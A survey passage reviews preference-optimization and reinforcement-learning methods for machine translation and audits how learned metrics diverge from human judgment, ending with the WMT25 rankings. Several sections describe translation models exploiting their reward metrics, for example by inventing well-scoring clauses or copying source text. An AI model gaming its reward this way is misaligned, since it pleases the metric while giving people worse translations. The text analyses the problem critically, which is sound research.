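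That evidence is weaker than it looks because the FLORES sentences were originally written in English. The "reference" is the original text, and the Chinese source is a translation that probably added an explanation for Chinese readers. For translation out of English, where the references are translations, the two metrics scored ALMA's output above the reference only 42% and 35% of the time. People may also disagree with the metrics. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), two professional translators both rated the human references above the output of all four trained models.

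Many researchers use a learned metric to rank several candidate translations, whether people or machines wrote them. This produces preference pairs quickly in any language the metric covers, but the preferences reflect the metric's scores rather than human judgments, and a policy trained on them can learn to exploit the metric's errors.

### The CPO loss

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) is a variant of DPO that Xu, Sharaf and colleagues designed for translation. They collected three candidates for each source sentence: the human reference, a translation by GPT-4 and a translation by ALMA. KIWI-XXL and xCOMET scored all three without using the reference as a guide. The candidate with the highest average score became the preferred output $y_w$, the one with the lowest became the rejected output $y_l$, and the team discarded the third. This gave about 2,000 pairs for each of ten directions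 between English and German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. The CPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}\Big)\Big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w|x)\big]$$

The preference term is the DPO loss without the reference model. The DPO loss would reduce to this term if the reference model gave every output the same probability, because the reference probabilities would cancel. The other term in the objective is the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred translation.

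DPO starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every pair has the same initial loss, 0.69. CPO has no reference model, so its initial preference loss depends on how the model already ranks the two translations. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value the team used, a pair with log-probabilities of −20 for the preferred translation and −18 for the rejected one has a preference loss of 0.80. Swapping the two log-probabilities would lower the loss to 0.60. CPO therefore gives more weight from the start to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. It also avoids storing a second model and running it on every pair, which the team says doubles the memory and computation DPO needs.

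Xu, Sharaf and colleagues use a theorem to justify CPO's preference term. They show that the term is an upper bound on the DPO loss, up to a constant, when the reference model is an ideal policy that always produces the preferred translation. But such a policy gives the rejected translation zero probability, which makes the constant infinite. The case for CPO therefore depends more on the experiments than on the theorem.

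The supervised term matters because DPO can widen the gap in probability between two translations while making both less likely. DPO did much better when the team added the same term to it, and they acknowledge that the combination could perform about as well as CPO. Much of CPO's advantage over plain DPO seems to come from imitating good translations. Leaving out the reference model mainly saves memory and time.

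### CPO's results

The team trained ALMA with CPO, with DPO, and with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred translations alone. The table gives average scores on WMT test sets from 2021 and 2022, which use different texts from the training data.

| System | From English: KIWI-XXL | COMET-22 | BLEU | Into English: KIWI-XXL | COMET-22 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 82.7 | 87.0 | 31.9 | 81.5 | 84.6 | 35.8 |
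| Supervised, preferred translations | 82.4 | 87.1 | 30.9 | 82.0 | 85.0 | 36.5 |
| DPO | 82.1 | 86.8 | 30.9 | 81.4 | 84.6 | 35.3 |
| CPO | 85.7 | 87.7 | 27.0 | 82.4 | 85.2 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4 | 83.8 | 87.7 | 33.2 | 82.6 | 85.6 | 37.1 |
| WMT winners | 84.8 | 88.4 | 39.0 | 81.2 | 85.6 | 43.6 |

CPO beat the other two training methods on both learned metrics. The claim that it matched or surpassed GPT-4 and the competition winners has weaker support. It holds for translation from English on KIWI-XXL, which was also used to help choose the training pairs, but the winners scored higher on COMET-22.

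BLEU fell by almost five points for translation from English while KIWI-XXL rose, and later audits of CPO examined this disagreement. A table in the paper converts differences in metric scores into the chance that people would prefer the higher-scoring system. By that table, the KIWI-XXL gain implies at least a 90% chance that people would prefer CPO, and the BLEU loss implies at least an 85% chance that they would prefer the original model. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues regard BLEU as outdated for strong systems, but the KIWI-XXL conversion is also unreliable when a model has been trained on that metric's choices.

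To check for metric bias, the team labelled the data with only one metric at a time and found similar gains on the other metric. BLEURT, which is outside the COMET family, also rose by about one point in each translation direction. They also argue that CPO could not have gained from metric bias alone, because DPO and supervised training on the same data failed to raise the metric scores for translation from English. That does not follow, because a more effective training method may also be better at exploiting a metric.

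The human evaluation is better evidence. Four bilingual speakers each rated 100 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations without knowing which model had produced which. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average rating was 4.86 for ALMA and 5.16 for the CPO model. The published win rates, 77.8% for the CPO model and 62.5% for ALMA, count every tie as a win for both. The CPO model had about 150 wins, 161 ties and 89 losses. If each tie counts as half a win, its win rate is 58%, with a margin of error of just under 4 points. This result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the test covered only one of the ten translation directions, and BLEU fell by just two points in that direction.

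About one in ten preference pairs came from human choices, and removing them hardly changed the results. The quality of the rejected translations mattered more. When the team replaced them with copies of the preferred translations that had words deleted or swapped, the KIWI-XXL score for translation from English dropped from 85.7 to 83.1, perhaps because a model learns little from mistakes it would not make itself.

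The study compared CPO with supervised training, DPO and outside systems. None of these baselines was an RLHF model, so the study does not show that CPO beats reinforcement learning. It also does not show that DPO is poorly suited to translation, because DPO's score depends heavily on its settings and the DPO model scored slightly below its starting point.

### Learning to prefer human translations

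In *Advancing Translation Preference Modeling with RLHF*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used the standard RLHF method but assumed that professional translations are better than a model's instead of collecting human preferences. They matched paragraphs from books published in both English and Chinese, and added translated sentences from an existing collection. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 7B model, which had extra training on Chinese text, to translate using one third of this data. For the rest, they paired each human translation with the fine-tuned model's output, trained a reward model to prefer the human version, and used that reward model for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

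The table shows verdicts between the RLHF model and the supervised model in one direction of English–Chinese translation.

| Test set and judge | RLHF model preferred | Tie | Supervised model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT23, GPT-4 | 61.5% | 4.7% | 33.8% |
| WMT23, people | 38.0% | 30.0% | 32.0% |
| FLORES, GPT-4 | 50.3% | 8.0% | 41.7% |
| FLORES, people | 56.0% | 18.0% | 26.0% |

Xu, Zhao and colleagues call the improvements significant but do not say how many translations people compared. They would have needed about 750 comparisons for a split of 38% to 32% to rule out chance. GPT-4's judgments also showed a larger gain on WMT23 than on FLORES, while human judgments showed the reverse.

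The method depends on the reward model learning what makes the human translation better. When the team started from the original Llama 2, which was trained on much less Chinese, the supervised model's translations were worse and should have been easier to distinguish from human ones. The RLHF model still did worse than the supervised model in the human evaluation.

The approach also depends on human translations being better than the model's. For a second experiment, the team used United Nations documents, which have plainer language. By CometKiwi's scores, the human translations beat the supervised model's only 50% of the time in French and 54% in Spanish, so the team relabelled the pairs with CometKiwi before training. The table gives the RLHF model's win rate on WMT23, calculated from the published shares and counting ties as half a win.

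| Translation from English into | Win rate, CometKiwi as judge | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| French | 56.4% | 46.0% |
| Spanish | 56.0% | 50.4% |
| Russian | 53.3% | 51.4% |
| Chinese | 65.4% | 57.9% |
| Arabic | 55.0% | 54.4% |

CometKiwi scores, which had also determined the preference labels, improved in every language. In GPT-4's evaluations, quality declined in French and barely changed in Spanish or Russian. Training only on translation into Chinese worked better for French than training on French itself, and GPT-4's evaluations favored the resulting RLHF model by 54.0% to 44.3%. Good preference data from another language may therefore help more than poor data from the target language.

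An earlier report by some of the same researchers, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), shows how one Chinese translation changed during this kind of training. The supervised model's translation left out that a family was prominent and well-to-do. After 800 steps of reinforcement learning, the translation included both details, but after 1,000 steps it was in literary Chinese. The report uses the example to illustrate a gain in faithfulness, though the final style would look odd in most modern texts.

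The only baseline was the supervised model, which had learned from one third of the human translations. The reward model learned from the other two thirds, so the RLHF model indirectly benefited from all of them. A supervised model trained on all the translations would have been a fairer baseline. The study also leaves open whether a reward learned from people's actual choices would have worked better.

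### Ranking a model's own translations

A model can also produce all the candidates itself. Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), from 2023, was an early method that did this, and its developers tested it mainly on translation. The model translates many sentences several times, a learned metric scores the results, and the model then trains on those above a threshold. Developers can raise the threshold and train again on the same stored translations. This takes less compute than PPO, which generates new translations at every step. But because the model trains only on high-scoring translations, it learns nothing directly from bad ones.

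Direct Quality Optimization (DQO) uses both. Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, which appeared at WMT25, trained a 500-million-parameter model that translates from English into 30 languages. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model translated each of 8,000 English sentences 65 times, into one of five languages.
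2. CometKiwi scored the translations, and the best one became the preferred output.
3. The program picked the rejected output at random from those that scored at least 0.005 lower.
4. The model trained on the pairs with DPO.

After five rounds, the average BLEURT score on FLORES rose from 76.1 to 77.9, and BLEU from 34.2 to 35.3. The learned metrics improved in all 30 languages, although training covered only Chinese, German, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. In Latvian, for example, the model began to respell foreign names consistently, as Latvian requires. It could not have learned this rule from the five training languages, so it must have learned the rule earlier but applied it unreliably.

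Professional translators then marked errors in 100 segments each of Japanese and Lithuanian, neither of which was a training language. They used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which classifies errors by type and severity. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors, and 25 for a segment that did not count as a translation.

| Language | Major errors per segment, before and after | Weighted error score, before and after | p-value |
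|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 1.15, 0.93 | 6.26, 5.22 | 0.012 |
| Lithuanian | 0.95, 0.80 | 6.40, 5.03 | 0.001 |

These are reductions in error of 17% and 21%. However, more than a third of the Lithuanian gain came from two segments, because the number of segments that did not count as translations fell from three to one. The Japanese result has no such outliers.

DPO worked here but failed in the CPO study, possibly in part because of where the pairs came from. Uhlig and colleagues drew each pair from the current model and replaced the pairs after every round. The CPO study used fixed pairs, and two of the three candidates came from sources other than the model being trained. The two studies also used different models and values of $\beta$ (0.5 for DQO), so we can't isolate the cause by comparing them.

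Uhlig and colleagues compared DQO with the model before training and with a version that imitated only the best translation, much as ReST does. The human evaluation included only DQO and the starting model. The study shows that ranking a model's own translations can reduce errors, but without an RLHF baseline, it doesn't show that DPO uses those rankings better than PPO.

### Rewards for individual words

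PPO normally uses one reward, given at the end of a translation. Ramos and colleagues instead gave every token a reward based on the errors that xCOMET marks. They set the reward at 8 for a token with no error, 4 for a minor error, 2 for a major one and 1 for a critical one.

Suppose the model translates "El comité no aprobó el presupuesto" as "The committee approved the budget", and xCOMET marks "approved" as a major error. The rewards for the five words are 8, 8, 2, 8 and 8. If PPO received a single low score instead, that score would apply to the whole sentence, although four of its words are fine. Marking errors word by word still has limits, because the actual mistake here is the missing "not". An absent word cannot receive a reward, so xCOMET has to mark a word that is present.

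The team trained three models: NLLB and Tower, which specialise in translation, and Gemma 2, a general language model. They applied supervised fine-tuning to each model, then PPO with either one xCOMET score per translation or a reward per token. For comparison, they also ran CPO on pairs that xCOMET had labelled. The table gives BLEURT scores for English-to-German translation on WMT24.

| Training | NLLB, 1.3B | Tower, 7B | Gemma 2, 9B |
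|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 61.4 | 69.2 | 66.1 |
| CPO | 60.8 | 68.2 | 66.8 |
| PPO, one reward per translation | 60.4 | 70.6 | 66.9 |
| PPO, a reward per token | 62.3 | 71.8 | 68.0 |

Token rewards improved scores by 1 to 2 points over a single reward in all three models. The average reward also rose more steadily during training.

More frequent rewards alone did not produce this gain. Ramos and colleagues tested other reward values with NLLB on translation into French, where the supervised model scored 74.4 on BLEURT and PPO with one reward per translation scored about the same. Token rewards with the standard MQM penalties (0, −1, −5 and −25) scored 74.3, while the team's own values scored 75.6. The team attributes the difference to smoother steps between levels of severity. However, values of −1, −2, −4 and −8, whose steps are the same size but in reverse order, scored only 74.4,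 so smoothness is not the full explanation. These values may have scored lower because negative values penalize every extra word, even a correct one. The single-reward baseline had no comparable set of values to adjust, so the new method had an advantage in tuning.

With token rewards, chrF for translation into French fell from 67.6 to 60.1 while BLEU rose by about a point. The team suggests that training favoured tokens over characters, but the two scores normally move together, and a divergence this large could indicate a problem with the outputs or the scoring.

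For human evaluation, two professional translators rated German translations of 200 WMT18 items from 0 to 100.

| System | Translator 1 | Translator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 59.5 | 53.2 |
| Supervised | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| PPO, a reward per token | 66.9 | 56.1 |
| PPO, one reward per translation | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| Human reference | 76.0 | 60.0 |

People saw little difference between the two kinds of reward, although the automatic metrics favoured token rewards for this model on the same test set. In another comparison, on WMT24 with the Tower model and equal numbers of texts from each length range, token rewards scored 2.3 points higher (82.6 to 80.3). The gap was widest for long texts, where a single score for the whole translation gives the least information about where the errors are.

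The version with one reward per translation is the closest to an RLHF baseline in these translation studies, because xCOMET was trained on human ratings. Comparing the two kinds of reward is therefore more informative than comparing with supervised training alone. However, the team did not run PPO with a reward model trained on preference pairs. Their CPO run also lacked GPT-4's translations, so its poor results do not show that PPO beats CPO as Xu, Sharaf and colleagues designed it.

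### Learning which token was better

xCOMET marks errors after the translation is complete. Feng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *MT-RewardTree*, train a reward model to judge each token as the policy writes it. This requires preference pairs that show where one translation became worse than another.

To build preference pairs, a program has a translation model start a sentence and propose its two most likely next tokens. After "The committee", for example, these might be "did" and "approved". The model completes the sentence three times from each token, and CometKiwi scores the six translations. If the three with "did" score higher on average, the program adds "did" to the sentence and repeats the procedure for the next position. Each pair consists of one translation with the higher-scoring token and one with the lower-scoring token, with identical text before that point.

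Feng and colleagues then train a small language model on these pairs with DPO. The reward for each token is the amount by which training changed its log-probability:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\,|\,x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\,|\,x, y_{<t})}$$

The sum of these token-level rewards over a translation is the quantity that DPO compares between two outputs. The two translations in an ordinary preference pair can differ from the first word, so the model gets little information about which tokens made one better. If the translations share a beginning, the difference must come from the tokens after it.

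The team tested the reward models on 1,200 pairs, 200 for each direction of translation between English and German, English and Chinese, and English and Russian. A model based on Qwen2.5 3B picked the better token 66.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% when trained on ordinary pairs. Chance cannot explain the difference with this many test pairs, but the reward is still noisy, since guessing would score 50%.

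The same model was correct on 86.3% of complete translations that began identically but only 62.8% of those that did not. MT-Ranker, an existing quality estimation model, reached 77.8% on the latter. CometKiwi also supplied the correct answers for all these tests, so the percentages measure agreement with CometKiwi, not people. Feng and colleagues use their reward model to guide or select translations as a system produces them, without training the system further. Their results therefore show that training on token preferences makes a reward model better at judging tokens, but they include no policy trained on those rewards and no RLHF baseline.

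### GRPO and rewards without references

GRPO works naturally with quality estimation, which can score every translation in a group without a reference, so training can use any text in the source language. As with long answers, GRPO's normalisation turns even tiny differences between scores into full-sized updates.

Some recent reinforcement-learning systems use rewards that need no separate metric. In *SSR-Zero* (2025), the translation model supplies its own reward. This removes the need for another model, but a system that misinterprets a sentence may well give its own mistake a high score. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) targets languages with little training material, for which learned metrics are also likely to be weakest. A round trip translates a sentence into the other language and back, so the original sentence can serve as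 the reference. However, a model could earn a high reward by leaving words untranslated, since they would return unchanged. A test of such a method needs judges who read the translation itself and a baseline trained with an ordinary quality estimation reward.

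## When translation metrics and human evaluators disagree

Translation researchers often use learned metrics to choose the preference pairs, supply the reward and measure the result. A mistake the metrics share can then go unnoticed throughout the experiment. A metric of a different design or people who read both languages may catch it, but neither check is fully reliable.

### An audit of CPO

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), the variant of DPO designed for translation, raised the ALMA model's scores on learned metrics but lowered its BLEU score. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, investigated why. They kept the original training settings and source texts but varied how they built the preference pairs. As before, the candidates were the human reference, a GPT-4 translation and ALMA's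 own translation.

The team compared each CPO model with ALMA before CPO training and with a supervised model that only imitated the preferred translations. They ran no RLHF baseline. They scored the models on 17,471 texts from WMT22, using only automatic metrics. The table gives average scores for translation from English.

| Training | xCOMET | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA before training | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
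| Supervised, on the translations xCOMET scored highest | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 |
| CPO, pairs chosen by xCOMET | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| The same, without human references | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| CPO, with ALMA's own translations only | 92.69 | 82.91 | 49.02 |

CPO raised both learned metrics but lowered chrF by 1.8 points. Supervised training on the same preferred translations raised all three scores, so the drop in chrF must come from how CPO uses the rejected translations. For translation into English, the metrics agreed, and chrF rose from 58.53 to 59.83.

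Removing the human references from the candidates eliminated the drop in chrF, but it also cut the gain on CometKiwi from 2.4 points to 0.8. These scores don't show whether the references taught the model something useful that chrF cannot measure or helped it exploit CometKiwi.

When the team always made the human reference the preferred translation, chrF fell to 39.81 and xCOMET to 86.97, even though the model was learning to favour human wording. The reference was also always preferred when chrF chose the pairs, because a reference matches itself perfectly, yet the trained model's chrF still fell to 42.50. A likely reason is that human and machine translations differ in many ways unrelated to quality. CPO can lower its loss by making anything that resembles machine output less likely, including good translations.

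Pairs drawn entirely from ALMA's own output avoid most of this. The team sampled 50 translations of each text and paired one that scored above ALMA's usual translation with one that scored below it. They tried nine versions of these data. In the best version, preferred translations scored about 5% above ALMA's usual xCOMET score and rejected ones about 10% below. Training on it gave a CometKiwi score of 83.47, almost as high as the original recipe, and a chrF of 49.11. The team chose this version by its results on the WMT22 test set, which slightly inflates its scores, but most of the gain in learned metrics evidently does not require a large change in wording.

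### What a second metric can confirm

When training on preferences derived from xCOMET scores also raises CometKiwi scores, the second gain may not be independent confirmation of the first. Both metrics belong to the COMET family, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that their scores move together because the metrics' developers trained them on similar data.

Suppose two metrics each pick the better of two translations 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%, so they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If they always make the same errors, they are right only 80% of the time when they agree, and the second metric adds no information. Real metrics fall between these extremes. Training against one metric also makes shared errors more common in the outputs, because the policy moves towards translations that this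 metric overrates, and related metrics often overrate them too.

Metrics that rank whole systems similarly can still rank translations of a single text differently. Kocmi and colleagues used five metrics to rank the WMT25 systems' translations of each paragraph, then grouped the ranks into deciles. For 24% of about 370,000 translated paragraphs, the highest and lowest placings were at least six deciles apart. Each preference pair compares translations of a single text, so the choice of metric can reverse many of the labels even if every metric ranks the same system first overall.

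chrF can fall without translations getting worse, since a good translation can differ in wording from the reference. The reference may also be mediocre. At WMT25, annotators scored the professional English-to-Chinese translations 82.1 out of 100, below ten of the machine systems. A model whose output became less similar to those references could well have improved.

Human evaluators would have to settle the conflict between metrics, and they have not done so for CPO. The original study's human evaluation covered only Chinese-to-English translation, but the metrics conflict on translation from English. The audit included no human evaluation.

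### A reward model that falls behind the policy

A reward model can give useful scores at the start of training and poor ones later. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) saw this in *RIVAL* when they trained Qwen2.5-7B to translate Chinese video subtitles into English. The subtitles had no existing translations, so GPT-4o supplied the better version in each preference pair and Qwen supplied the worse one. The reward model learned to pick GPT-4o's version 99.5% of the time.

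The team then ran GRPO, and the reward kept rising, but the translations were worse than those of a model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's translations. Some contained material that was not in the source, and the reward model scored these highly.

The reward model's accuracy of 99.5% is suspiciously high, because careful people disagree about translations far more than 0.5% of the time. The model had probably learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. Li, Yu and colleagues attribute the figure to the uniformity of their data. Once training had changed Qwen's output, it no longer resembled the bad examples the reward model was trained on, so the scores no longer indicated translation quality.

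Their remedy is to train the policy and the reward model in turn. After each round of GRPO, the policy translates the texts again. The reward model learns to rank GPT-4o's translations above these new ones and some of the policy's earlier ones, and the policy then trains against the updated reward. In the table, GPT-4o rates the accuracy of the subtitles.

| Model | Accuracy rating | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
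| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 2.52 | 64.03 |
| Supervised, on GPT-4o's translations | 2.97 | 65.89 |
| RIVAL, first round | 2.69 | 65.22 |
| RIVAL, second round | 3.28 | 66.27 |
| RIVAL, third round | 3.06 | 66.49 |

The first round is the natural baseline because it is essentially ordinary RLHF with a fixed reward model, except that the preferences came from models instead of people. After one update of the reward model, the policy overtook supervised training. In the third round, GPT-4o's rating fell while CometKiwi still rose, so the updates seem to delay this disagreement more than they prevent it. GPT-4o also wrote the translations that the policy was learning to match, so its ratings may partly reflect how closely the policy's translations resemble its own.

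In a second experiment, the team used Chinese and English texts from earlier WMT competitions and gave the reward model an extra output that predicts BLEU. These are the results for English-to-Chinese translation.

| Model | BLEU | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 31.50 | 65.41 |
| Supervised | 38.77 | 71.39 |
| RIVAL, preference reward only, first round | 33.34 | 69.64 |
| RIVAL, preference reward only, third round | 30.14 | 71.91 |
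| RIVAL, with predicted BLEU, third round | 39.39 | 72.60 |

With the preference reward alone, BLEU and CometKiwi diverged after the first round, much as they did with CPO. Both rose when the reward included predicted BLEU. Some of the BLEU gain came from training for it, but CometKiwi rose too, so the conflict was avoidable here. The gains did not carry over to other languages. On English to German, which was not part of the training, the final model scored below the untrained Qwen on both metrics, though its scores fell less than the supervised model's.

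### Errors that quality estimation misses

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) looked for bad translations that score well on quality estimation. In one example, a model has to translate an English sentence about gymnastics safety into Chinese. MetricX, used here for quality estimation, gives scores from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect. It gave −2.36 to a translation into Korean instead, and −2.05 to a Chinese version with an invented clause about athletes concentrating on training without worrying about safety. According to the team, a model that repeats the source gets a perfect score.

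The invented clause shows how quality estimation can favour length. If additions don't lower the score, training won't discourage them, and a longer text has more room for phrases that score well. There is also less evidence that the metrics are reliable on long texts. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that researchers usually establish a metric's reliability on single sentences, while WMT25 applied the metrics to whole paragraphs.

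Each metric has its own weaknesses. In tests by the WMT25 organisers, CometKiwi-XL scored untranslated source texts at 0.23 and human references at 0.55. Replacing the first quarter of a reference with source text lowered its score to 0.46, the same score as leaving that quarter out. Copying source text would therefore do little to improve a policy's CometKiwi score, though it might improve its MetricX score a lot.

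Liu, Ouyang and colleagues designed a reward, WALAR, that adds two checks to MetricX:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language} \\ r_{\text{MetricX}}(x,y) + 20\,F_{\text{align}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A language identifier makes the first check. The second, $F_{\text{align}}$, uses a multilingual model to pair source words with output words of similar meaning. Precision is the number of pairs divided by the length of the output, recall is the same number divided by the length of the source, and $F_{\text{align}}$ is their F1 score. Additions lower precision and omissions lower recall.

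The Spanish sentence "El comité no aprobó el presupuesto" has six words. A translation that matched all six but added six unmatched words would have a precision of 0.5 and an $F_{\text{align}}$ of 0.67, which gives a reward of 13.3 out of 20. The check penalizes small errors with large consequences much less. "The committee approved the budget" has five words, all matched, and receives 18.2. "The committee did not approve the budget" receives 18.5 if "did" has no match. Omitting "not" lowers the reward by only about 0.3 points, so detecting the error still depends on MetricX.

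The team trained three models with GRPO on this reward, using no human translations. They tested the models on 1,414 translation directions from FLORES-101, a smaller version of FLORES-200. The table shows results for one of the three, LLaMAX3-8B. The supervised version learned to imitate whichever of 32 translations scored highest on the same reward. SpBLEU is a form of BLEU that works across writing systems. Gemini 3 Flash compared each output with a reference.

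| Training | spBLEU | xCOMET | MetricX | Gemini rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMAX3-8B before training | 17.27 | 64.97 | −7.42 | 57.25 |
| Supervised, with WALAR's choices | 18.82 | 67.27 | −6.70 | |
| GRPO with WALAR | 19.49 | 71.34 | −5.40 | 67.03 |

The agreement between spBLEU, xCOMET and Gemini is better evidence than a gain on MetricX alone, since none of the three supplied the reward. It also shows that overlap with the reference wording and scores on learned metrics can improve together. But any output in the wrong language got the lowest possible score in both the learned metrics and Gemini's ratings, and WALAR made such outputs rarer. Part of the gain therefore comes from writing in the right language, which is useful but easier than translating well. The comparison with the supervised version is more informative about the training method, because WALAR and the supervised version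 learned from the same reward. NLLB, a much smaller system built only for translation, still had a higher spBLEU, at 24.32.

### How people mark errors and what it costs

One of WMT25's two methods of human evaluation was Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which sets a fixed penalty for each type and severity of error. The organisers used it for translation from English to Korean and from Japanese to Chinese. They cut each document to at most 12 sentences so that annotators would not tire.

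They used error span annotation (ESA) for the other 14 language pairs. The annotator marks each error as minor or major, without a type, and then gives the whole segment a score from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first should make the score more consistent, because the annotator has just looked at them. MQM and ESA still treat the same mistake differently. If a translation says that the committee approved the budget when the source says it did not, an MQM annotator records a major error and the formula subtracts a fixed amount. An ESA annotator also records a major error, but can then give the segment a score of, say, 20 or 60.

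An ESA task took about an hour and covered several systems' translations of one kind of text. Kocmi and colleagues had each segment annotated twice. At the average times they report, the 14 language pairs required about 106,000 annotations and 2,100 hours, or roughly eight hours for each system in each pair. Comparing a new method with an RLHF baseline on the same scale in one translation direction would take about two days of annotators' time.

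In contrastive annotation, an annotator sees several translations of the same text at once. If two systems make the same error, the annotator is likely to mark it the same way in both, but may miss it in one if the translations appear an hour apart. The annotator also reads the source only once. But annotators judge each translation partly by comparison with the others, so a mediocre one may look good next to two bad ones. This matters less when testing a training method, because the aim is to compare two models, not to give either an absolute score.

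### How far annotators agree

At WMT25, all ESA annotators working on the same language pair also completed one identical task. The organisers used it to calculate the correlation between annotators' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Translation from English into | Annotators | Seconds per segment | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 40 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 62 | 0.69 |
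| Italian | 7 | 101 | 0.51 |
| Japanese | 40 | 89 | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 39 | 96 | 0.23 |
| Maasai | 4 | 57 | 0.17 |

Annotators who worked more slowly or marked more errors did not agree more. A high correlation may depend more on the translations than on the annotators. The average scores for Egyptian Arabic ranged from 77 for the best system to below 1 for the worst, and any two people will give similar scores when the gap is that large. All the Chinese systems averaged between 70 and 89, so differences in strictness and taste affect agreement much more.

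A system's average score can still be useful when agreement on single segments is low, because each average comes from about 400 annotations and random differences mostly cancel out. Shared or systematic errors do not cancel out, and a closer look at the Serbian results found some. Serbian can be written in Cyrillic or Latin script, and this task called for Cyrillic. Some annotators marked every word of a translation in Latin script as wrong, and their scores for such segments ranged from 10 to 90. Others did not mark nonexistent words as errors.

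A researcher with translation experience re-annotated nine versions of 40 documents and also marked especially natural passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Tencent's system and the human translation stayed near the top, while Claude 4 and one commercial service did notably worse than in the official results. GemTrans, a mid-ranked system, had the largest share of its words in especially natural passages, 5.7% compared with about 4.2% for the human translation, but it also made many grammatical errors. An error count does not measure this naturalness. Because these are one person's judgments, they are more useful as evidence of faults in the official scores than as a replacement for them.

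The human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs that had them, which weakens the case for any metric that treats the reference as ideal. This result does not establish that the systems translate better than professionals, because different agencies produced the human translations and annotators may also have favoured a more literal or more familiar style.

### What happened at WMT25

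The organisers first ranked the systems automatically by putting five scores on a common scale and averaging them. Three scores came from the metrics xCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi, and two from GPT-4.1 and Command A, language models given an ESA-style prompt known as GEMBA. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system from Tencent, came first in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. In their preliminary report, the organisers warned that systems trained or tuned on these metrics could have inflated scores.

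The warning did not always reach readers. The Decoder's *Tencent open sources two high-performing translation models* reported that Tencent had taken first place in 30 of 31 language pairs. That count matches the automatic ranking, but people evaluated only 16 of the pairs. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) called the results state of the art in September, two months before the organisers presented the human evaluation results at the conference.

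Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall in the human evaluation, placing in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs. The table compares Tencent's human scores with those of the best system in nine pairs. A range of ranks means the annotators' scores could not separate the systems within it. The ranks include the human translation.

| Translation from English into | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Best system | Shy-hunyuan-MT's rank |
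|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 88.2 | 88.4 | 2–4 |
| Italian | 78.7 | 79.4 | 1–4 |
| Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 2 |
| Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 2 |
| Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 8–12 |
| Estonian | 70.3 | 78.8 | 5–6 |
| Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 77.0 | 11–16 |
| Bhojpuri | 1.7 | 94.9 | 19 |

The organisers describe the system's human results as considerably lower than those of the top systems, which is true only for some languages. In eight of the 14 pairs scored with ESA, it came within four points of the best system. In ten pairs, it was the best of the systems that met the competition's limits on size and openness. The automatic ranking was badly wrong for Arabic, clearly wrong for Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese, and only slightly wrong for several other languages.

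The Arabic case shows how metrics can be wrong together. These are the scores for three of the systems.

| System | CometKiwi | xCOMET | MetricX | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.388 | −5.7 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 0.267 | −7.6 | 84.5 | 79.5 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | 0.265 | −7.8 | 84.1 | 78.4 | 77.0 |

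All three learned metrics put Tencent's system well ahead. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian Arabic the task required, and quality estimation models normally are not told the target language. The two language model judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, were told, and both rated Tencent's system lowest of the three, but the margin did not indicate how people would react. GPT-4.1 was also judging its own translations in one row, although Command A agreed with it.

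### How Tencent trained its system

*Shy-hunyuan-MT at WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training Hunyuan-7B in two phases. In the first, several large language models translated the training texts, and Hunyuan-7B learned to imitate these translations, which Zheng and colleagues call pseudo-references because they stand in for human ones. The second phase was reinforcement learning. According to Kocmi and colleagues, it used GRPO, with rewards from the largest version of xCOMET and from GEMBA run on DeepSeek V3.

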